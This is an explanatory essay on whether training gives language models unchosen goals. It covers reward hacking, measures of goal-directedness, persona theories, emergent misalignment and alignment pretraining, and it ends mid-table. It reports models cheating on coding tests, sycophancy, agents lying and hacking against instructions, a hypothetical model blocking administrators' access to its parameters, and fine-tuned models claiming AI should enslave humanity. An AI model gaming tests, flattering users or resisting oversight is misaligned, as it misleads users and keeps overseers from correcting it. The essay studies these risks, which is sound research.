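# Goal-directed behaviour in trained AI systems: sources of risk and alternative training aims

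## How AI systems are trained and why their goals are in question

Large language models are computer programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, in two stages. The network first learns to imitate human writing, then goes through a long period of trial and error in which developers reward outputs and actions that succeed. Developers therefore choose the model's behaviour only indirectly, and it sometimes surprises them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have argued for years over whether this training gives systems goals that nobody chose and how dangerous such goals would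 be.

### Learning to predict text

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The procedure compares this with the token that the human author in fact wrote, and nudges the parameters so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the quantity that training drives down is the log loss:

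$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0 if the model assigned it a probability of 1, 0.69 if it assigned one half, and 4.6 if it assigned one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

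Predicting text well requires more than a grasp of grammar. The next line of a sales pitch or a ransom note depends on what its writer wants, so a model that captures something of this will predict the line better. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes the training material as "a large fraction of everything ever digitized". To generate new text, software picks a next token according to the trained model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Used this way, a model trained to predict text imitates people, meaning that it produces what they would produce in the same situation.

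During pretraining itself, though, the text already exists and the model's predictions don't change it, so no prediction can improve its score by changing anything in the world.

### Three uses of reward

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program or a person gives it a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage needs no human text to copy. Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning.

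Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution, and let it write out a private "chain of thought" before it answers. Training reinforces chains of thought that end in a correct answer, regardless of the steps they contain. In agentic training, the model learns to complete tasks by using software tools or interacting with people, and it receives a reward if it succeeds. Alignment training, which aims to make a system do what people intend, rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that a second AI system, built to predict those raters, would score highly.

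Training tasks differ in what determines the reward. For an equation, the reward depends on an answer key, which leaves the system little to influence. For an agentic task, it depends on the state of some files or a website, which the system may be able to bring about in several ways, including ways the developers would have forbidden had they thought of them. When the reward is based on approval, it depends on a person's judgement. Bengio points out that raters can miss things or fall for flattery, and that text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than true text. The resulting habit is called sycophancy, and it is probably the chatbot fault that most users have encountered.

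*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes such scores as proxies. A user's rating stands in for a helpful conversation, and a passed software test stands in for working code. When the proxy and the purpose diverge, training optimises for the proxy. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only returns text. A scaffold turns it into an agent. The scaffold is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and controls which outputs are released. Suppose a user wants a program fixed. The model writes a command to open a file, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then writes a correction, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and returns the results to the model as text. This loop continues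 until the model writes that the work is finished or the scaffold stops it. The same model can therefore answer questions in a chat window or run a company's servers, depending on the code around it, and part of an agent's goal comes from instructions it receives after training.

AI agents now do a good deal of work unaided. Public models' abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and fail 75% of the time at complex code for running models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, extrapolating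 from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees internally.

### Dispositions, and what "seeks" means

Worries about these systems usually concern dispositions rather than single bad answers. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A model can have one that nobody has observed because those circumstances have not yet come up, just as glass is fragile before it breaks.

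*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) illustrates how conditional such tendencies are. The experimenters gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of episodes overall. In their reasoning, they sometimes called the tests "the source of truth". The other two, both Claude models, followed the specification without being told to. When the experimenters added one sentence saying whether the test or the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. The five models were disposed to pursue the measured goal when the instructions left the priority open.

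*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "misalignment" for outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes other than those that developers and users intend. An isolated mistake, such as a wrong date, is therefore not misalignment, but a consistent tendency to err in ways that please the user is, even if each error is small. Misuse differs from misalignment because the harmful aim comes from the user, although a model that complies with such a user despite its safety training may also be misaligned.

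Writers on the subject often say that systems "seek", "try" or "want". These words are shorthand, and Bengio explicitly says that he is not making a claim about inner life. People use the same shorthand when they say that a plant seeks sunlight. The plant bends because cells on its shaded side grow faster, but the phrase is still useful for predicting which way it will bend. Similarly, a system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded, and it continues to do so after training has ended and the rewards have stopped. This description does not assume experience or feeling, so even someone who is certain that no machine could be conscious can accept it.

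In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke complains that people confuse reward hacking with reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would score well and acts on the result. Meinke's example is an agent in a boat-racing game that earned its points by spinning in circles. It hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A language model may well have that concept, since its training text is full of discussions of how AI systems learn. It could therefore seek reward without hacking it, for example by noticing that it could rig a software test but behaving perfectly, only because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

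Bengio's phrase about pursuing what training rewarded is also partly theoretical. A model that behaves well in training acts as if it wanted many things, such as to help the user, to finish the task and to please whoever is scoring it. These descriptions all fit its behaviour in training, but they predict different behaviour once circumstances change. Such a description is useful only if it predicts the new behaviour correctly, and experiments must determine whether Bengio's does.

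### The argument in outline

Bengio's essay and the longer paper by Bengio and colleagues share a case against the present recipe. It has four steps.

1. **Human text carries human aims.** People wrote it while pursuing goals, so a model that learns its patterns also learns patterns of goal pursuit. Survival and control over one's circumstances are common themes in that text.
2. **Reward favours outputs for their effects.** Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score, by whatever route. The product is behaviour that steers towards outcomes, including some that no designer specified. Bengio and colleagues call goal-directed behaviour of this unplanned kind implicit agency.
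3. **Pursuit of almost any goal favours survival and control.** A system that no longer runs finishes nothing. Staying in operation and gaining control are therefore instrumental goals, things to seek because they help with something else.
4. **More capable systems trained this way become more dangerous.** A larger model with longer training is better at finding actions that achieve its goals. If the goals are wrong, that improvement makes matters worse.

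The first two steps independently support the same conclusion, so refuting only one of them does not defeat the argument. The third step concerns what follows if the systems have goals. The fourth requires the further assumption that safeguards do not improve as fast as the systems do. On the second step, Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, uses an analysis of incentives to argue that if breaking a safety rule still increases reward after an imperfect monitor's penalties, training can favour behaviour that treats the rule as an obstacle. Recent incidents have made the whole argument urgent. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a 2026 conference talk, Bengio describes systems that cheat, lie and hack computers against their instructions.

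Each step has critics. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, rejects the usual reading of the first step and argues that a language model plays characters who have aims, much as an actor does, without taking on aims of its own. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the second step, arguing that reward changes a network during training but does not become what the network pursues. Some recent evidence supports Turner's view. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) tried to reproduce, on the open model Olmo 3, a method that Apollo Research and OpenAI had used to try to detect reward-seeking, and did not find the effect. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the third step and found only a weak pull towards a few of the supposed common means. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and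 Sayash Kapoor dispute the fourth step, arguing that the danger lies much more in the power people give AI systems than in capability itself.

OpenAI also resists the fourth step, but from a different position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It gives safety as one reason, since such a system could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. If that is right, more capable AI could help reduce some of the risks it creates, but this would mean relying on systems whose own goals are in dispute.

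Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) observes that qualitative arguments dominate the discussion of why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning, and proposes a way to measure the training pressures responsible. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research wrote the paper together, which suggests that researchers who disagree about the answer can still agree on what to measure.

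### Predicting agents and being one

If the risk comes from training systems to imitate people and to bring about outcomes, one response is to train them for something else. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, who tries to change it to get what it wants. LawZero's safety argument concerns hidden goals in the predictor itself and rests on assumptions. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the larger agents that someone might build on top of the predictor.

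A predictor can understand agents without being one. A chess commentator can foresee that Black will give up a rook, and explain the trap behind it, without caring whether the trap works. Bengio and colleagues want a system that can forecast planning and deception in this way.

Yet a pretrained language model is already a predictor, so the distinction is harder to draw than it looks. If such a model is given the opening of a document in which a determined hacker is at work, and a scaffold carries out each command it predicts, the resulting system is, for practical purposes, a hacker. The proposed system is supposed to differ in two ways. It would assess whether a statement is true rather than predict what somebody would write next, and its training would never favour an answer because of the answer's effects.

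Suppose someone asks an AI system how likely a bank is to fail within the month, then publishes the answer. A high probability may itself start a run on the bank. A pure predictor would account for this effect like any other cause and report the probability that the evidence supports. An agent with an interest in the bank could choose its answer to bring about the result it preferred. The two systems might sometimes give the same number, and readers could not then tell which kind of system had produced it.

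## What makes a trained system goal-directed

Distinguishing an agent from a pure predictor requires examining more than a single answer. The evidence can come from the system's behaviour across many situations, its internal workings, or how training selected its answers. Each approach has its own definition of a goal. All three definitions classify a chess engine as goal-directed, but they give different results for simpler devices and language models.

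### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is the best way to predict what it does. He called this treatment the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow its circuits and rarely knows its program, but can predict its next move by working out what a sensible player who wanted to win would do. If such predictions work, the computer meets Dennett's criterion. Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance* explains that it does not matter whether the computer "really" wants to win.

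*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves left or right. The measure compares how well the move can be predicted by assuming the mouse is trying to reach the cheese with how well it can be predicted by guessing at random.

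To compute it, one first writes down a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average score that a mouse could achieve, one then finds the behaviour that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. The result is a set of model mice, $\Pi_U$, that differ only in how well they do at getting cheese. The real mouse, whose behaviour is $\pi$, takes its score from the model mouse that predicts it best:

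$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the mouse observes before making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm increases with the probability that the model mouse gave to the real mouse's move. The second is the score for guessing uniformly at random.

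If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model mouse gives each of its moves a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A blind guess gives each move a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.69 or log 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. If the mouse moves at random, no model mouse beats the blind guess and the score is 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores log 2, which makes sense because it must be keeping track of the cheese to avoid it so reliably.

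The score is best read as evidence that the system did not succeed by chance. MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of optimal behaviour in a small grid with a cliff. The score fell as they widened the goal from one square to four, because more undirected paths would also have reached it. Bengio and colleagues use the same idea in their safety argument. They write that intention is hard to establish but leaves a statistical trace, in that the system reliably reaches an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach.

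The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator thinks to include. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for "wanting" to take exactly the actions it takes, so applying the measure to a language model's own text would reveal little. A system strongly directed at something nobody measured can score close to zero. The measure is also hard to calculate in realistic settings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler test: whether behaviour is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations.

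### Goals as internal representations

On a second view, a goal is something inside the system that steers it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as representations that control behaviour rationally and combine with other representations, including knowledge of the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury while training for a marathon starts to stretch after learning that it helps, without having to be drilled in the new behaviour separately.

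Psychologists use this feature to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. They let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old spot was acting on a goal, and one that keeps going there was acting out of habit.

A representation of this kind could be quite ordinary. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are built around a language model and store their beliefs and plans as English sentences. It argues that they have beliefs and desires by the criteria of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking takes place in an inner language. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds good evidence that language models represent the world, such as the state of an Othello board, but treats whether they have robust dispositions to act as a further question. A system can represent where the enemy king stands in chess, for example,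 without anything in it favouring the king's capture.

### LawZero's three pillars

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, need not prefer anything. If developers train it with log loss, its best policy is to report the frequencies in the data. But if they give one category double weight in the loss, the classifier has a preference. When the true odds are fifty-fifty, its best policy is then to report a 67% probability for the favoured category.

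LawZero compares a predictor's answer with what the evidence supports, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare a system's behaviour with random behaviour. An excellent weather forecaster's behaviour is far from random, even though the forecaster has no stake in whether it rains.

LawZero names goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence as the three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Each pillar is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has all three. A highly intelligent system with a fixed goal cannot affect the world if it has no means of acting, and a system with many tools but no goal has no reason to use them for any particular end.

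*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same proposal, claimed that removing any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss of control. The 2026 version claims only that this would substantially reduce the risk. The weaker claim seems right, since a user can restore a missing pillar by writing a goal into a prompt or adding tools to a scaffold. The earlier paper also argued that a goal requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of an arbitrary preference to pursue it, though a text file is enough to store that state.

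### Four test cases

| System | Prediction | Representation | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | Yes, but hardly an agent |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, if it evaluates positions and searches | Yes |
| Classifier that labels chess moves good or bad | Not if nobody plays the moves | It represents good play, but nothing steers by it | No |
| Language model continuing a villain's speech | Depends on what one measures | Perhaps, while the speech lasts | Not as a predictor; yes once a scaffold acts on the text |

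Dennett was willing to extend the intentional stance even to a thermostat, according to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books. The formula also counts a thermostat as goal-directed, since one that always switches the heater correctly scores log 2 each time, like the mouse. But this test is easy to pass, because the formula compares the goal hypothesis only with blind guessing. A one-line description of the mechanism would predict the thermostat's behaviour equally well without mentioning wants. Abel and Ho's criterion better separates the thermostat from a person who wants warmth. If someone leaves a window open, the person closes it, while the thermostat only runs the heater. A typical chess engine can do more than the thermostat. It scores positions and searches for moves that lead to good ones, so if a programmer reversed the scores, it would use the same knowledge of chess to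 lose.

When a language model continues a poisoner's speech in a play, it can best predict the next line by treating the poisoner as wanting the king dead. If the prompt adds that the king died overnight, the poisoner's plans change. This gives some reason to think that the model represents the aim and combines it with the facts of the story. However, it would do the same for the king's physician if he spoke next, and the speech harms no one as long as it remains only text. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that such a model is not goal-directed as a predictor, though a scaffold can easily make it so.

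### When labels become moves

The classifier is the most awkward case for LawZero. Critics of the 2025 paper point out that anyone could train a network to grade chess moves and then play whichever move it grades highest. The result is a chess player, but the network is the same and only the name for its outputs has changed, from "classifications" to "moves". If renaming the outputs is enough to make a classifier a player, then describing a system as a predictor means little, since almost any language model fits that description.

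LawZero's defenders reply that what matters is how training selected the outputs. Suppose the owner wants to lose to a grandchild and uses the classifier to find the worst move. A classifier trained for accuracy still grades moves correctly, so the owner loses as planned. If training had instead favoured whatever labels led to wins, including in games whose owners were trying to lose, the classifier would tend to call bad moves good and good moves bad whenever its owner wanted to lose, and the owner would win anyway. The two systems look the same as long as people play the top-graded move, but they behave differently when someone uses the grades differently.

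The same comparison would work outside chess, and it gives the vague phrase "all else being equal" a test that one could run.

However, it does not restore a sharp distinction between agents and predictors. The network combined with the rule that plays its top-graded move is an agent, whether or not the network alone is one, and people who act on a predictor's answers can have a similar effect.

The defenders accept that agency comes in degrees. They think it becomes more likely as training depends more on outcomes, over longer periods and with tighter feedback from the world. A system trained for years on a company's share price would be at one extreme, a classifier scored only on its labels would be near the other, and today's language models would fall in between. The defenders also accept that a network trained to copy an agent's outputs might become an agent even if its own training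 never depended on outcomes, so the relevant history includes where the training data came from.

### Ability and effort

A system that fails at a task may have lacked the ability, or it may not have used the ability it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model applies to a goal it has been given:

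$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the result on the task, and "full" means the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A model would score two thirds if it built a 17 cm tower when random stacking averaged 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm.

The experimenters gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block repeatedly, but the readings had a random error of about 10%. To estimate each model's ability, the experimenters asked it only to work out the height of a single block, then simulated the towers that a model with that accuracy would build. In other tasks, the model had to split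 the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, a fifth of its actions went wrong and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted it.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to bring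 it to a full score.

These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the experimenters left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers train models to be brief and finish promptly as well, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what that training favoured. Everitt and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, but much of the safety worry is about goals from other sources.

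### Inside a model that navigates

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour and internal representations together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid in view. Every step was optimal in open grids, as were 67% of steps in mazes. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on quirks of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

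When there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The experimenters suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small, harmless example of behaviour directed at something nobody asked for.

They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the goal and the model's position within two steps on average, but identified walls poorly. On the reconstructed maps, 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many errors look like sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Some of those matches must be due to chance, since on open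 ground two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal. The real grid still predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one.

Another probe tested for plans in the model's activity. It recovered the next five moves in 7% of cases from activity before the model had reasoned, compared with 0.1% by chance. When applied to activity after reasoning, the probe was better at recovering the next move but worse at recovering longer sequences.

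A goal in Abel and Ho's sense must also guide the system's behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses the map to make its choices. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in one layer at the positions where the probe had found the map, the model's choices stayed the same. They could change its choices only by altering all the layers at once, at other positions.

### How much depends on the observer

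In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their examples target MacDermott and colleagues' formula. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so its wandering is indistinguishable from searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. These examples do little to weaken the formula. Every strategy is equally good in both, and the formula gives exactly 0 when no action affects the outcome. This is the right result, because the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of a goal.

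Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might be satisfied with cream cheese, or with cheese tomorrow. Each of these descriptions may fit what the mouse has done so far, and someone has to choose one before measuring anything. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

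Examining a system's internals may not reveal its goals either. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal, and part of a goal can lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and did no better than chance at telling from the raw parameters which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about larger models, since Arghal and colleagues recovered a good deal of information from a model's activity. But that information was mostly about where things were and which move came next, rather than what the model preferred.

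Dennett's position was less sceptical than it sounds. In *True Believers*, he contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, a plain internal fact, with the view that it is like having style, which is partly a matter of interpretation. But in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that the patterns people describe in terms of belief and desire impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". An observer chooses the vocabulary but can still be wrong about the pattern. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, perhaps even indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that the agency is real.

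Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions, and they recommend observing systems in realistic simulations. Their AI example is a language model that blocks administrators' access to its parameters. Observers could argue indefinitely about whether it is trying to keep running or to keep intruders out, but they can all check whether it blocks access, whether it finds another way to do so when someone closes off the first, and what its training rewarded. The choice between the descriptions matters because they predict different behaviour when the person asking for access is entitled to it.

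## Whether imitating people passes on human goals

A model that blocks administrators' access may never have received a reward for doing so. It may have picked up the behaviour from its pretraining text, along with the grammar. Bengio and colleagues consider this plausible. The argument has four premises:

1. People write in pursuit of aims.
2. Predicting what they write requires a model of those aims.
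3. A system that generates text from such predictions acts on the aims it has modelled.
4. Those aims include self-preservation and, where it helps, deceit.

Few people would dispute the first premise or the last. The second is also well supported. For example, the next line of a ransom note depends on what its writer wants.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Crime novelists model murderers in great detail, and hardly any of them kill people.

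### The simulator and its characters

The pseudonymous writer janus developed this objection into a theory in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which compares a pretrained model to a set of physical laws for text. On janus's account, the model determines how a scene unfolds, and characters with goals appear in the scene, but the model itself has no preference for any character or ending, so it is a mistake to ask what the model wants.

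Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extends this picture to the finished product in its 2026 essay *The persona selection model*. Pretraining teaches a model a wide range of characters, or personas. Later training then narrows down which of them the model portrays when it writes the assistant's side of a conversation. Each training example counts as evidence about what the assistant is like:

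$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\ \propto\ P(y\mid x,\text{persona})\times P(\text{persona})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response that training reinforces, and $P(\text{persona})$ is the weight the persona had beforehand.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can work. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a well-meaning persona and 1% to a malicious one. The malicious persona would put a security hole in half of its answers, while the well-meaning one would do so by accident in one answer out of a hundred. One training example with a hole raises the probability of the malicious persona to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class, both personas would have supplied it and the probabilities would not change. Real training adjusts parameters without explicitly calculating these probabilities, and Anthropic thinks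 the strict version of the idea is too strong for the evidence.

Some of the assistant's odder behaviour seems to come straight from the pretraining text. The experimenters started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and later training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them. The experimenters had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, though, so the model only had to fill in what it was.

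Anthropic leaves open whether the personas account for all of a system's goal-directedness. One extreme view, called the "shoggoth" view after a fictional monster, is that the model has alien aims of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system, which runs the assistant but has no goals of its own. When experimenters gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. A hidden agent with steady aims would presumably have responded more sensibly.

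A coin-flip test gave a less reassuring result. A user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a request for a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user then flips the coin, and the model has to continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model, which had only gone through pretraining, typically gave each side about 50%.

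This is a small case of a prediction biased towards a preferred outcome, which a pure predictor must never make. It counts against the strict form of the operating-system view, but also against blaming imitation, since the bias was absent after pretraining and appeared only later.

The distinction between simulator and character offers little protection once a scaffold carries out a character's commands, but it does change what to expect when the prompt changes who is speaking. A character's aims should shift with the speaker, while aims in the model itself should remain.

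### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one very narrow task could change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Nature Asia notes in English that it also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

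The 20% comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a longer list of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The control experiment matters more than either figure. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The persona account predicts this, because a teacher who supplies flawed code on request isn't acting maliciously.

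OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona" feature. The model became more misaligned when they strengthened the pattern and less misaligned when they suppressed it. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning seems to have brought out a type of character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

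Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same reply twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in internal activity reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four subjects, and the patterns overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Fine-tuning on bad data normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

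These results are striking, but they come from one fairly small model. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may explain part of the benefit. Nadaf extracted the pattern after the model had already been trained as an assistant, so it is unclear whether the pattern came from pretraining. The original control also failed at this scale, because models that Nadaf trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

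A rival explanation is that the broad change is easier for training to find than the narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes this view to Soligo and colleagues, who had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different narrow subjects shift in nearly the same internal direction. Both explanations could be true, but one of Nadaf's results favours the persona account. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects made the model more misaligned than mixing subjects alone could explain. One would expect this if the model treats the data as evidence about a person, since someone who gives reckless advice about both money and medicine is probably reckless in general.

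Other experiments complicate the picture:

- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how misaligned a model's answer to a given question would become from its internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. The tendency was partly there already.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% by strengthening individual features. Yet fine-tuning on human-written documents that contained the same kind of material did not reliably have this effect. Turning that material into instructions and responses did.
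- Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might. Others behaved harmfully and described themselves as aligned.

Vetter and colleagues' result bears most directly on the four premises. Training on text about bad people had little effect, while training on examples of the assistant behaving badly had a large one. This suggests that a model trained to imitate people learns to imitate many characters, some of them hostile, and that a fairly small amount of further training can make a hostile one dominant. It doesn't follow that imitation makes models hostile by default, and GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' selected questions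 before they fine-tuned it.

### Reading about AI

Human writing also contains a great deal about AI, much of it unflattering. A model that has learned that AI systems scheme against their makers, and that its own character is an AI system, might infer that its character would scheme too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The versions differed only in what the training text said about AI. For two versions, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

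The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI system designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the system's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Text about AI | Misaligned answers, covered situations | Misaligned answers, other situations |
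|---|---|---|
| Left as found | 45% | 40% |
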